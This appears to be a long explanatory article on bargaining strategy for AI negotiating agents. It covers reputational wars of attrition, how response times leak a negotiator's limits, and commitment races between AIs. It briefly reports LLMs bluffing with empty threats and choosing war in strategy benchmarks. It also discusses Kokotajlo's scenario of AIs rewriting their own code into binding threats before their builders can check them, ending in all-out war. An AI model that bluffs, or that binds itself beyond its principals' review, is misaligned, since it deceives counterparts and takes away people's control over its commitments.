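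Differences in patience matter more as obstinacy becomes rarer on both sides. In the third row, the seller's side gives way at once 68% of the time when each side is 10% likely to be obstinate, and 90% of the time when each is 1% likely. Abreu and Gul proved that if the sides can choose among many demands, delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, and the shares depend only on patience. A side that loses 5% a round then gets two thirds of the surplus against one that loses 10%.

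Replying slowly should hurt an agent less in this limit than in Rubinstein's game, where an agent that needed ten times as long to reply could end up with about 9 out of 100. Abreu and Gul found that once both sides have made their demands, the outcome doesn't depend on who makes offers or when, provided both can make them frequently. Taking 10 seconds to reply instead of 1 should then matter little if the deal loses hardly any value in that time.

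Delay can return when the seller's cost is private. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, Pei and Vairo (2023) studied a buyer facing a seller whose production cost is either low or high. Suppose the buyer's agent offers 50 to the earlier seller, whose cost is 20 or 60. A high-cost seller would lose money at that price, so it can credibly refuse and demand the full 100. A low-cost seller would want to do the same unless it meant a long wait. Pei and Vairo show that such delays persist no matter how rare obstinate bargainers are, provided the two costs are far enough apart and the low cost is likely enough. If the buyer's agent found out the seller's cost beforehand, it would have no reason to make such an offer.

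### Who can have a reputation

*Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of this research, also describes an earlier result by Roger Myerson for the case where only one side, rather than both, might be obstinate. If both sides are patient, the possibly obstinate side gets close to its full demand, even if delay hurts it more than the other side. A person who can obviously change their mind is in roughly the weaker position when bargaining with software that may have a fixed minimum it won't go below. An operator could exploit this by giving a few of its agents real minimums, as long as opponents know that some agents have them but can't tell which.

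A firm that uses one agent for many negotiations is at a disadvantage. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser model a central party that bargains with two others at once, where all three see every concession. The central party is either obstinate in both negotiations or flexible in both, so giving way in one shows that it would give way in the other. It never gets more than it would from two separate negotiations, and it gets less when its reputation for obstinacy falls between those of its two opponents, because conceding to the weaker one means conceding to the stronger one as well. The weaker opponent benefits, especially when the other dispute is larger.

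Even if who conceded stays hidden, news of any agreement hints that the central party was flexible. A purchasing firm that runs the same agent against two suppliers would do better to keep even the existence of a deal private until both negotiations are over.

### Commitments that wear off

An agent may also give way because its commitment has lapsed. A board can change a price limit, or people can forget a public promise. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen model commitments that last for a random length of time, after which a negotiator can commit again. In the model, the two sides start by committing to incompatible terms and agree as soon as one commitment lapses.

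A simplified calculation shows what the terms might be. Suppose each commitment has a 10% chance of lapsing in any round, and payoffs again shrink by 5% a round. An agent whose commitment has just lapsed can accept the other side's terms or bind itself again and restart the stand-off. A new stand-off would last five rounds on average and be worth 40 to each side, so the committed side must leave its opponent at least 40 and can demand 60. If commitments lapse only 1% of the time, a stand-off lasts 50 rounds and is worth 14 to each side, so the committed side can demand 86. This matches Ellingsen and Miettinen's finding that commitments which wear off faster lead to more equal terms. They also found that a side does better on average if it is more patient or less risk-averse than the other.

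Commitments that expire after every round cause no delay. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both sides can bind themselves at the start of each round, at a small cost that rises with the share they commit to. The proposer has no reason to commit, because it can see what the responder has committed to and offer exactly that. The responder takes advantage of this. With a discount factor of 0.9 and many rounds, the proposer gets about 47% and the responder about 53%, the reverse of the split without commitments.

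For a designer, then, a limit that resets every round is much safer than one that lasts until a manager happens to review it.

### What people do in a stand-off

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory in *Bargaining and reputation*. Two people made demands, and if these clashed, each repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. In some versions, participants could also meet computer players that never gave in. Some participants copied the computers' demands, as the theory predicts, while others opened with demands low enough to satisfy an obstinate opponent. But participants made aggressive demands too often and held out for longer than they should have.

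In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) tested whether being able to walk away shortens a stand-off. They had 392 students in Norway and Denmark take turns making offers over a sum that shrank by 10% a round. In the main versions of the experiment, a quarter of each student's opponents were computer players that always demanded 70%. In half of the versions, either side could end the talks, leaving each with a third of the sum.

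Under the rule for alternating offers, an alternative worth 33 shouldn't affect someone who can expect at least 47 from bargaining. The alternative matters here because giving way to an obstinate opponent yields only 30. A sensible person would take the 33 instead, so an opponent gains nothing by pretending to be obstinate.

| Between two people, when robots were also in the pool | No exit | Exit worth a third each |
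|---|---|---|
| Opening demands for 70% | 45% | 13% |
| Average delay | 1.6 rounds | 0.3 rounds |

The exit option nearly eliminated delay, but it didn't save money. The share of the surplus lost differed by only 2 percentage points between the two versions, and that difference could be due to chance. Each immediate exit destroyed a third of the sum, and students left too readily. Those who left at once were facing an average demand of 65%, so many gave up about 35% of the sum to take 33%. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this mainly to dislike of unequal splits. An AI agent that compares the offer with its alternative could avoid this loss and keep most of the benefit.

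Without robots, only about one opening demand in ten exceeded two thirds, with or without an exit. Heggedal and colleagues think that people imitate obstinacy only when they share a belief about what an obstinate opponent would demand, and that the robots supplied this belief. Widely used negotiating software with a known floor might create a similar shared belief in a real market. Embarrassment seems to have had little effect, because the share of students who demanded 70% hardly changed when they learned after each game whether they had faced a robot or a person.

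Outside the laboratory, stand-offs seem to end less one-sidedly than the theory suggests. A 2024 bargaining lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare summarises field studies of union contracts. Strikes were more common and longer when there was more private information, but the two sides often compromised, and one side rarely conceded everything.

### Language models in a war of attrition

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) had copies of Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, play a war of attrition. The agents could exchange messages, and in each round they could continue or surrender. An agent won a prize of 5 if its opponent surrendered first. If neither had surrendered by round 30, the game ended and both were treated as having surrendered.

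Before fine-tuning, a notable share of games ended in mutual surrender, especially near the end. This is the worst outcome because both agents take losses from the fight and neither wins the prize. After the researchers fine-tuned the model towards equilibrium play, mutual surrenders fell to zero and more games ended with one agent giving way.

The study is weak evidence of how LLMs would handle a stand-off in which waiting leads to large losses. Waiting reduced an agent's payoff by 2 in the first round, and the loss halved each round after that, so the total never reached 4. After five rounds, an agent could lose only about 0.1 more by holding out to the end. A bargainer whose deal loses 5% of its value each round is under much more pressure. The program also treated badly formatted answers as decisions to continue, which added to the mutual surrenders at round 30. Both agents were always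 the same small model, trained towards a known solution.

In the same study's version of Chicken, the agents struggled to settle which of them should swerve, even with several rounds of messages and after fine-tuning. They settled it consistently only when another fine-tuned LLM added instructions to their prompts. A rule that both agents follow may therefore do more to end a stand-off than talking during it.

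Newer models have been tested mainly in other kinds of conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that 65% of games between LLMs ended in war, compared with 42.5% when the models could communicate. GPT-5 went to war in 96% of its games across all versions, far more than some others. If such differences carry over to bargaining, an agent could have a reputation before it makes any demand, simply because others know which model it runs on. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark based on a two-player strategy game, losing models almost never conceded gracefully, and 28% of their late-game messages were bluffs about threats they couldn't carry out. Neither game lets the loser keep 40 out of 100 by giving way, so a model that fights on in these games might still negotiate sensibly.

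### Choosing when to give way

Since neither people nor LLMs seem to follow the equilibrium closely, an agent should estimate how its actual opponents behave. When both sides demand 60 and payoffs shrink by 5% a round, the 10% threshold still works as a rule, so the agent should hold out while the opponent is more than 10% likely to give way in the next round.

That chance usually falls over time, because the opponents most willing to give way have already done so. Suppose 10% of opponents are obstinate and each of the others has a 15% chance of giving way in any round. At the start, the chance that an unknown opponent gives way is 13.5% a round. After about ten rounds, a third of the remaining opponents are obstinate and the chance has dropped to 10%. The agent should give way then if it has heard nothing new. Its losses from the first ten rounds are no reason to continue, because it can't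 recover them.

Conditions can also change during the stand-off. In *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (2023), Gieczewski models a conflict in which the costs of fighting rise and fall unpredictably. Each side gives way when conditions turn sufficiently against it, so holding out for a fixed number of rounds is a poor rule.

Gieczewski also finds that conceding part of the prize can help if it reduces the opponent's incentive to fight more than it reduces one's own. Suppose the seller's agent raises its offer to the buyer from 40 to 48. If the buyer's agent holds out, it now risks 5% of 48 to gain 12, so it needs a 20% chance of success per round instead of 10%. The seller's agent also has less to gain by winning, but its threshold rises only to about 17%. In Abreu and Gul's model, the same offer would badly hurt the seller's side by revealing that it is flexible. A partial concession is therefore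 safer when the opponent already knows that the agent is flexible than when the agent's strength depends on seeming inflexible.

### Thinking during the stand-off

A stand-off is a good time to think because the agent would often be waiting anyway. In the equilibrium where both sides demand 60, an agent that waits one round loses 2 through delay but gains 2 on average because the opponent might give way. These amounts cancel out, so an agent that spends the round thinking pays only for the computing.

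What the agent learns can be valuable. In the earlier example, each side is 50% likely to be obstinate after 16 rounds, and a flexible agent with no further information expects 40 whether it gives way or holds out. If it could find out for certain which kind of opponent it faces, without the opponent realising, it would give way to an obstinate one and get 40, or hold out against a flexible one and average about 52. It would then expect 46 overall, so the information is worth 6.

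If the agent had irrevocably committed to its demand for 60, it would average about 26 from that point on. Learning that the opponent was obstinate wouldn't help, because the agent couldn't act on the information. An agent that plans to keep thinking after it makes a demand needs a commitment it can abandon.

Whether an agent can think without losing value also depends on its opponent. If the opponent will never give way, three rounds of thinking reduce the 40 on offer by 14%, to about 34, and gain the agent nothing. If both agents are thinking and neither is prepared to give way, each loses the same 14%.

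Each side may also wait for the other to do the research. *Information Acquisition in a War of Attrition* (Kim and Lee, 2014) models players who can pay to learn about something that affects both their payoffs. If a player can't prove what it has learned, it may delay conceding for strategic reasons, or both may pay to learn the same thing. But unprovable information also gives each player more reason to investigate. When research is cheap, the two effects cancel out, and the players expect the same payoffs as if they could prove their findings.

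## Controlling what response time reveals

When an agent stops to think before answering an offer, the other side can see how long it took. If it takes longer when an offer is nearly good enough, an opponent can use the delay to estimate its limit. Researchers have studied this leak in people, in the laboratory and on eBay. There is less evidence on AI agents, and it comes from outside negotiation.

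### Why close decisions take longer

Psychologists usually explain the pattern with the *drift-diffusion model*. A person considering an offer gathers noisy evidence for accepting or refusing it, and answers when the running total reaches an upper limit (accept) or a lower one (refuse). A generous or terrible offer moves the total quickly toward one of the limits. When accepting and refusing are about equally attractive, the total wanders and the answer takes longer.

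If μ is the strength of the push, b is the distance to either limit and the noise has a standard size, the average decision takes

(b/μ) × tanh(bμ).

With b at 2, that is 1 second when μ is 2, 1.9 seconds when μ is 1, and close to 4 seconds when μ is near zero.

An opponent can profit from this. Suppose the buyer's agent opens with an offer of 15 to the earlier seller, whose cost is equally likely to be 20 or 60. Both kinds of seller refuse, but the offer is only 5 below the low-cost seller's cost. Suppose that seller takes more than ten seconds to refuse 70% of the time, while the high-cost seller takes that long only 20% of the time. After a slow refusal, the cost is 78% likely to be 20, and binding to a price of 20 is worth 62 on average. After a quick refusal, the agent should bind to 60, which is worth 40. The agent averages 50 overall, compared with 40 if it ignored the timing.

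A low-cost seller that hesitates this often gains only 12 on average. If it always refused quickly and the buyer's agent still trusted the signal, the seller would gain 40.

### Bargaining with a visible clock

*Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) tested this on 156 students at Ohio State University. A seller named a price for a voucher worth nothing to the seller and between 0 and 100 to the buyer. Only the buyer knew its exact value. If the buyer refused, the seller could make one more offer, with both sides' payoffs cut by 20%.

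Buyers had 11 seconds to decide. In the hidden version, sellers learned nothing until the 11 seconds were up. In the visible version, sellers got a message as soon as the buyer had decided, but it didn't include the decision.

In both versions, buyers took longer to refuse a price when they gave up more by refusing, and they refused fastest when the price was above their value. Sellers could exploit this when the timing was obvious. In one experiment, 66 students played the seller against recorded refusals, with each buyer's decision time shown on the screen. Of these, 57 tended to ask for more after slower refusals. They earned 14.1 on average, against 11.6 for sellers who had faced refusals in the original game without seeing the times. In the other experiment, where students had to notice the timing for themselves, the same comparison showed no gain.

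Buyers disguised their timing only in some conditions. Students who played the visible version from the start behaved as if timing didn't matter. Those who switched to it after playing the hidden version answered faster than buyers whose timing was hidden, perhaps because the new line in their instructions drew attention to the clock, but their speed still reflected what they were giving up. Sellers who could see the timing earned 13.7 after a refusal, compared with 10.7 for those who couldn't. Buyers earned 18.4 instead of 21.1, though that difference could be chance.

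A negotiator that hurries to hide a close decision is more likely to choose the worse option. In the drift-diffusion model with the drift rate μ at 0.5, lowering the decision threshold b from 2 to 1 shortens the average decision from 3.0 seconds to 0.9, but raises the chance of this error from 12% to 27%.

Visible timing can even stop a buyer from thinking. Konovalov and Krajbich analysed a simplified game in which buyers see at once whether the voucher is worth more than the price, but must pay a little to learn its exact value. If timing is hidden and learning costs less than 1 on the 0-to-100 scale, there is an equilibrium where buyers with something to gain take the time to learn. Making timing visible replaces it with an equilibrium in which every buyer answers fast, because a seller who saw a slow refusal would ask for about 70 instead of 34. Buyers with something to gain then accept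 or refuse at random, without learning the voucher's exact value.

But hiding response times may shrink the two sides' combined gain. In *The Value of Response Time Information in Supply Chain Bargaining*, Chen, Zhao and Thonemann (2023) ran two experiments in which a retailer proposed wholesale prices to a supplier whose production cost the retailer didn't know. When retailers could see how long suppliers took to answer, they opened with lower proposals and ended up paying less. Suppliers earned less, but the two sides together earned more. A supplier's agent therefore has a reason to hide its response times even where a marketplace operator would prefer to show them.

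### Hours of hesitation on eBay

Laboratory decisions take seconds and involve made-up values. In *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) looked for the same pattern in 1.02 million eBay exchanges from 2012 and 2013. Buyers can offer less than the list price, and the seller has 48 hours to accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. The table shows median response times.

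| Decision | Clear case | Close case |
|---|---|---|
| Seller accepts | 0.8 hours (offer at the full list price) | 2 hours (offer at 20% of it) |
| Seller refuses | 1.3 hours (offer near zero) | 1.8 hours (offer at 70% of the list price) |
| Buyer refuses a counteroffer | 3.0 hours (seller moved 10% of the way to the buyer's offer) | 5.6 hours (seller moved all the way) |

Offer size was about half as strongly related to response time when sellers refused as when they accepted. This limits the damage to sellers, because the buyer can use the information only after a refusal. Sellers who refused slowly were also more likely to accept the buyer's next offer, as we would expect if a slow refusal means the offer was almost good enough.

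These records alone can't show that the size of an offer causes the delay. Sellers who attract better offers may also check their messages more often. So Cotet and colleagues acted as buyers and made 3,586 offers of varying size on trading cards worth about $10 to $20. Sellers again accepted better offers faster, and the effect was the same size as in the eBay records. The effect on refusals was also about the same size, but with only 644 refusals it could have been due to chance.

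The records also can't show what a seller was doing during a two-hour gap. For much of that time, the seller was presumably asleep, working or unaware of the offer. Waiting for a better offer doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because hardly any acceptances came in the last hour before the deadline, and sellers with fairly good offers were less likely to accept the longer they waited.

It is also unclear whether eBay buyers exploit the signal in a seller's response time. Buyers were less likely to make a second offer after a slow refusal, even though a slow refusal should encourage them to try a slightly higher offer. Only about 10% made a second offer, and this group is too small and unusual to show whether buyers adjust their prices to the seller's speed.

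In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong and Waisman (2025) suggest that slow sellers may put buyers off because buyers take delay as a sign of strength, since a seller with little to gain from a deal loses little by waiting. To separate the effect of delay from the effect of the item, they used each seller's delay in an earlier negotiation with a different buyer over a different item. They estimate that doubling a seller's average delay of 5.4 hours makes buyers 6% less likely to make a counteroffer and a sale 4% less likely, while raising the final price by $0.74. Long delays mattered less when the offer had arrived between midnight and 5 a.m., when the seller was probably asleep. But Fong and Waisman can't tell whether anyone delayed on purpose.

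A slow answer can therefore suggest either hesitation or patience, perhaps depending on the length of the delay. If an AI agent pauses for 20 seconds, an opponent will probably assume it is computing. If it pauses for six hours, the opponent will probably assume it is delaying as a tactic or waiting for a manager's approval.

### Whether an AI agent leaks in the same way

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether an LLM negotiator thinks longer when an offer is near its limit. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) is the closest negotiation study. Across 720 games, its models spent roughly 70–80% of their output on reasoning hidden from the opponent, and they reasoned less as the games went on. But these figures are averages over all decisions, so they don't separate offers near the limit from the rest.

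The best evidence from outside negotiation is Davidson (2025), *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*. People and six reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, which removed the most obvious difference, people took 31% longer to choose and the models' reasoning grew by 51% to 306%. For most models, reasoning lengths also fell into two clusters, short for clear cases and long for close ones. If an LLM treats offers the same way, its response time could reveal more than a person's.

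The timing of a single reply may still reveal little. The correlation between a model's reasoning length and one person's response time on the same pair was 0.15 to 0.19, but rose to 0.85–0.93 when Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs. Much of the noise came from the people, so these figures don't show how much an opponent could learn from the timing of one reply from an agent. An opponent that meets the same agent hundreds of times can also average its response times.

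Results on other tasks are mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models reasoned for longer on problems that took people longer, after controlling for problem length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no such general link when the task involved made-up words.

Even if an operator hides the reasoning, the response delay still indicates its length. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens a model writes, and that turning reasoning on can make a reply take more than ten times as long. On a busy server, time spent waiting for other users' requests would make the delay a less reliable measure of reasoning length.

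Some AI opponents could probably infer something from a negotiator's response time. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, tested people and models on a card game in which two partners must play their cards in ascending order without communicating, so the only clue to a partner's hand is how long the partner waits. The behaviour of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, best fitted a strategy of inferring the partner's lowest card from the wait. Unlike people, the models didn't seem to adjust efficiently to a particular partner's pace. However, the game was cooperative and built around timing, and the text-based models mostly received the elapsed time in their prompts. An LLM negotiator that isn't given timestamps can't use response times, but its operator could analyse them with an ordinary statistics program.

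A developer can test whether a particular agent's response times reveal its limit by giving it offers at different distances from that limit, many times each, and timing the replies. If the times don't vary with the distance, the developer doesn't need to disguise them.

### Ways to hide the timing

The simplest remedy is to send every reply after the same fixed time. The hidden version of the laboratory game did this with an 11-second window, and buyers, who took 4 to 7 seconds on average, rarely ran out of time. The same protection would add more delay for an agent whose thinking time varies more. Suppose an agent needs 5 seconds for 90% of offers and 40 seconds for the 10% that are close calls. Holding every reply for 40 seconds raises its average response time from 8.5 seconds to 40. If the deal has a 0.1% chance of disappearing each second, the added delay reduces the deal's expected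 value by about 3% per reply, on top of any share the agent loses by being slower than its opponent.

A random delay is a poor substitute. Adding up to 20 seconds to each reply would spread the quick ones over 5 to 25 seconds and the slow ones over 40 to 60, so an opponent could still tell them apart.

The designer could instead stop the agent's thinking at 10 seconds and have it always reply then. This loses little if accepting and refusing are in fact worth about the same. But the two can also look close because the agent knows too little, as with the two prices in the 20-or-60 example, and then more thinking can be valuable.

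A fixed delay should cover acceptances as well as refusals. Cotet and colleagues cite research in which negotiators were less satisfied with a deal when the other side accepted their first offer immediately, because they suspected they could have done better. That dissatisfaction could hurt a firm that wants to trade with the same supplier again.

For decisions that take days, the agent can announce in advance when it will answer. Konovalov and Krajbich give the example of an employer who doesn't want to show how keen it is on a candidate. But the agent then can't accept a good offer early without revealing its interest, and the other side has until the announced date to find another deal or bind itself first. Because the announced date gives an innocent reason for the delay, the agent may also lose any appearance of strength it would have gained by waiting.

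Hiding the reasoning text is very easy and worth doing, since the text could reveal far more than the timing does, but it doesn't change the delay. Turning down the model's reasoning effort shortens replies but lowers their quality. According to *Exstill* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averages 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at an effort setting of 25 and 76.3% at 100, using about 2.5 times as many tokens at the higher setting.

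Lowering the effort setting may not remove the leak either. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found that two open models' reasoning lengths tracked human response times equally well at low, medium and high effort. The test was weak because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on most tasks.

An agent can also work out its answers before any offer arrives and then reply to each one immediately. On eBay, 38% of sellers set a price above which the site automatically accepts an offer, a price below which it automatically refuses, or both. This approach is fast, removes the timing signal, and works well when only the price is open. With ten terms to negotiate, there are too many possible offers to prepare for. A buyer who can keep making offers can also exploit a fixed threshold by raising the price a little each time until the seller's software accepts.

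## Deciding when the other agent can predict you

Response times give an opponent only a hint about an agent's limit. An opponent that could read the agent's code, or run a copy of it, could find out before making any offer what the agent would do. If the agent works out what its opponent has committed to and then chooses its best response, an opponent that can predict this also has good reason to commit to an extreme demand.

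### Why agents might race to bind themselves

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that AI systems could bind themselves long before they had thought enough. The argument starts from agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies because they threaten any agent they expect to give in without retaliating. He also calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats, since once a threat exists, giving in leads to a better result than refusing.

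Reputation usually discourages this behaviour. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, so refusing may be worth a beating. The argument therefore applies only where the stakes are high enough, or reputations weak enough, that a single encounter matters more than later ones.

Between two such agents, whichever commits first can largely dictate what the other does, as in the Chicken table. Each agent has a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic, but the advantage of going first pushes it to commit before it knows as much as it should. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either grabbing the larger part of a growing pot or passing it on. Both do better if they keep passing, but each does best by grabbing just before the other would.

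When one agent can predict the other, which of them moves first depends on what each already knows when it chooses, and has little to do with which chooses earlier. If the buyer's agent works out on Monday that the seller's agent will bind itself on Friday, and plans around that, the seller's agent has in effect moved first.

In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end badly, two AIs mainly want to protect themselves. Each thinks briefly about commitment races, then alters itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One treats any demand for more than the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, and the other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*. When they meet many years later, they fight an all-out war.

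Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. If two sides can divide 100 however they like, both definitions give 50 each. Suppose that in the machine-part example, where any price from 300 to 400 suits both firms, a law forbids selling below 333. The buyer can now gain at most 67, while the seller can still gain 100. The Nash solution remains 50 each, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the buyer about 40 and the seller about 60. If the buyer's agent has bound itself to refuse less than 50 and the seller's agent to refuse less than 60, they can never agree, even though neither demands more than a standard definition of fairness gives it.

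Kokotajlo argues that AIs may make brutal threats and fight ruinous battles even though people seldom do. A person can't make a lifelong commitment at will, but software may be able to by changing its own code. Other agents may also find such a commitment easier to believe, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo held these claims only weakly in 2019, but by September 2020 he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

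### When learning more makes an agent worse off

In the 20-or-60 example, learning the seller's cost could hurt the buyer's agent only through the delay, because the agent was free to ignore what it learned. When the opponent can predict the agent, the ability to learn can itself hurt the agent.

Suppose the seller's agent can bind itself to demand either 50 or 80, and the buyer's agent can find out which before it answers. If the demand is 80, the buyer's agent does best by taking the remaining 20. The seller's agent can predict this, so it demands 80. Now suppose the buyer's agent will demand 50 without looking, and the seller's agent knows this. Demanding 80 would now earn the seller nothing, so its agent demands 50. The buyer gets 20 if its agent looks and 50 if it doesn't.

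Even with messages blocked, the buyer's agent might discover the seller's commitment by reasoning about what an agent in the seller's position would do. Giving in would then be its best option again. An agent that notices this danger has a reason to stop thinking about its opponent and commit immediately. If both agents do this, they may commit to incompatible demands.

### Following the policy chosen before learning

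One proposed answer is *updatelessness*. An ordinary agent takes the best action given everything it now knows, whereas an updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned those things, based on its beliefs at the time.

Suppose the seller's agent predicts whether the buyer's agent would accept 20, and is right 90% of the time. It demands 80 if it expects acceptance and 50 if it expects refusal. A buyer's agent that would accept gets 20 nine times out of ten and 50 otherwise, an average of 23. One that would refuse gets 50 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 45. Refusing is therefore the better policy. But once a demand for 80 has arrived, an ordinary agent will accept it, because 20 is better than nothing. An updateless agent refuses and loses the 20, but it rarely receives such a demand because the seller's agent usually predicts that it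 would refuse.

This works only if the prediction is fairly accurate. If the seller's agent is right with probability a, refusing averages 50a and accepting averages 50 − 30a, so refusing is better only when a is above 62.5%. Against an opponent that is just guessing, the agent should take the 20.

The right policy also depends on how many sellers respond to predictions. Some may have committed to demanding 80 whatever the buyer's agent does. In the table, the other sellers' predictions are still 90% accurate.

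| Sellers that demand 80 regardless | Buyer's average if it would refuse 20 | Buyer's average if it would accept 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23 |
| 10% | 40.5 | 22.7 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 80% | 9 | 20.6 |

The main objection to updatelessness is that it binds the agent to beliefs formed early and with little information. For example, an agent that adopted a policy of refusing because it guessed that 10% of sellers were rigid would do badly if the true figure were 80%. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a whole set of commitments at once, and agents again have a reason to do this as soon as possible. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that no real commitment had been possible.

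The agent could plan in advance to start accepting 20 if it learns that most sellers are rigid. But sellers that can predict this plan have a reason to become rigid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Martín Soto argued over this problem in the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which actions should depend on which information. Making actions depend on more information lets the agent respond well to some opponents but also lets others exploit it. The best balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs about which opponents it will meet, so two agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

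A reader of Soto's post suggested a compromise in which an agent updates on its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto suspected that some other agents would exploit it.

Updatelessness also helps much less when both sides have it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* (DiGiovanni, 2023) points out that two agents that each refuse to be swayed by the other's demand are playing simultaneous Chicken again. Suppose each agent can bind itself to demand 80. It should do so if it thinks the other is less than 60% likely to do the same. If both start out thinking the chance is 40%, both bind themselves and get nothing.

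### Whether capable agents would reward a commitment

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to avoid commitment races, because they wouldn't reward an opponent for binding itself early. An agent can choose a split it considers fair and refuse anything worse with a probability that rises with the unfairness, a rule DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy. If the buyer's agent considers 50 fair, it would accept a demand for 60 slightly less than five times in six, and a demand for 80 slightly less than five times in eight. The seller's side would average just under 50 in both cases, so its agent gains nothing by demanding more than 50, however early it binds itself.

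The rule would also make the clash between the two fairness standards less likely to end talks. If the seller's agent sincerely believes it deserves 60, talks fail about one time in six, whereas talks between two rigid agents would fail every time.

DiGiovanni objects that the Fair Policy discourages greed only in opponents that adjust to it. An agent following the policy refuses to adjust to its opponent for fear of exploitation, and the opponent may refuse to adjust for the same reason. The opponent may make an unconditional demand because it expects most agents to comply. The agent's refusals then destroy deals without changing anyone's behaviour.

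If all agents adopted the Fair Policy and agreed on what was fair, the problem would disappear. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect them to. Agents may enter high-stakes negotiations well before they are extremely capable. The most effective way to bargain also depends on whom an agent meets, so agents with different histories could learn different methods.

Yudkowsky has also proposed a milder response than outright refusal. If the other side rejects the deal an agent considers fair, the agent offers a series of deals that are progressively worse for both sides, with its own payoff falling slightly faster. If the fair deal is worth 100 to each, the next might be worth 98 to the agent and 99 to the other side, and the one after that 96 and 98. If both agents do this, they should meet at a deal that wastes some of the surplus but is better than conflict, and neither gains by starting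 from a greedier idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni worries that an agent might decline to agree to a milder fallback. Suppose the seller's agent is confident that the buyer's agent will back down to avoid a conflict. A milder fallback would make conflict less of a deterrent, so the buyer's agent might demand more. The buyer's agent could promise not to, but the seller's agent would have trouble checking what the buyer's agent would have demanded without the fallback.

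Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. Soto notes that as a Go program improves, it can beat humans more easily but not copies of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more for themselves.

Kokotajlo accepts that good rules for avoiding the race may exist. But people would still have to make sure their AIs follow them, and an AI might bind itself while it is less wise than the people who built it. Everyone in this exchange thinks capable agents could avoid disaster, and DiGiovanni expects that they usually will, partly because more opponents accept fair demands than greedy ones. They disagree about how safe it is to rely on this. The sceptics are more convincing on one point, because whether an agent benefits from refusing an unfair demand depends on the other agents in the population, and it can't work that out by reasoning alone.

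### Choosing a demand before looking

Another reply denies that there is any hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) concerns artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that learn about each other by running simulations. According to the post, such an agent can think for as long as it likes about what to demand, provided it binds itself before reading the other side's commitment. An opponent would gain nothing by rushing to commit, because the agent would choose its demand without knowing about that commitment.

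Agents that choose without looking may still make incompatible demands, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the overlap between the demands. Suppose each side demands 51 of 100 points. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus another half point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, so this small overlap wastes only 6 points. Larger overlaps waste much more. Under the same rule, two demands for 60 leave each side with 20, and two demands for 67 leave both with nothing.

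The author partly withdrew the argument within four days. One doubt was that an agent, while still deciding, might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to learn of the commitment. A more serious flaw concerned an exception the agent might want to add to its policy.

Suppose the buyer's agent decides to give in to a seller that bound itself to 80 without knowing that the buyer's agent would make this exception. The exception gains the buyer 20 whenever it meets such a seller. It also can't encourage sellers to bind themselves, because it excludes any seller that knew about it. Since the exception appears to have no drawback, other agents have a reason to add it too. But if they do, a seller that binds itself early, without knowing about the exception, does well, and the race may start again.

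A commenter replied that refusing a rigid agent can still discourage agents from making themselves rigid, even if they can't simulate their opponents in detail. If greedy agents often made themselves rigid and hid it, others would learn to suspect every rigid agent and refuse them all. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* says this might be right but no longer expresses confidence that races would end fairly. It keeps the graduated penalties as a way to limit the damage when demands overlap a little.

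### People who can choose not to look

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested whether people understand the advantage of not looking. In Copenhagen, 254 participants played one of four versions of a bargaining game for 15 rounds. In each round, player A demanded part of 100 points, and then player B did the same. If the demands added up to 100 or less, both got what they asked for. Otherwise, both got nothing.

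In the main version, B had to decide before each round whether to see A's demand, and A learned B's decision before making the demand. If B looks, A can demand nearly everything, because B does best to take whatever is left. If B doesn't look, the two are in effect moving at the same time, and an even split is the obvious choice.

| Average result | B chose not to look | B chose to look |
|---|---|---|
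| A's demand | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| A's points | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| B's points | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Share of the 100 points paid out | 92% | 77% |

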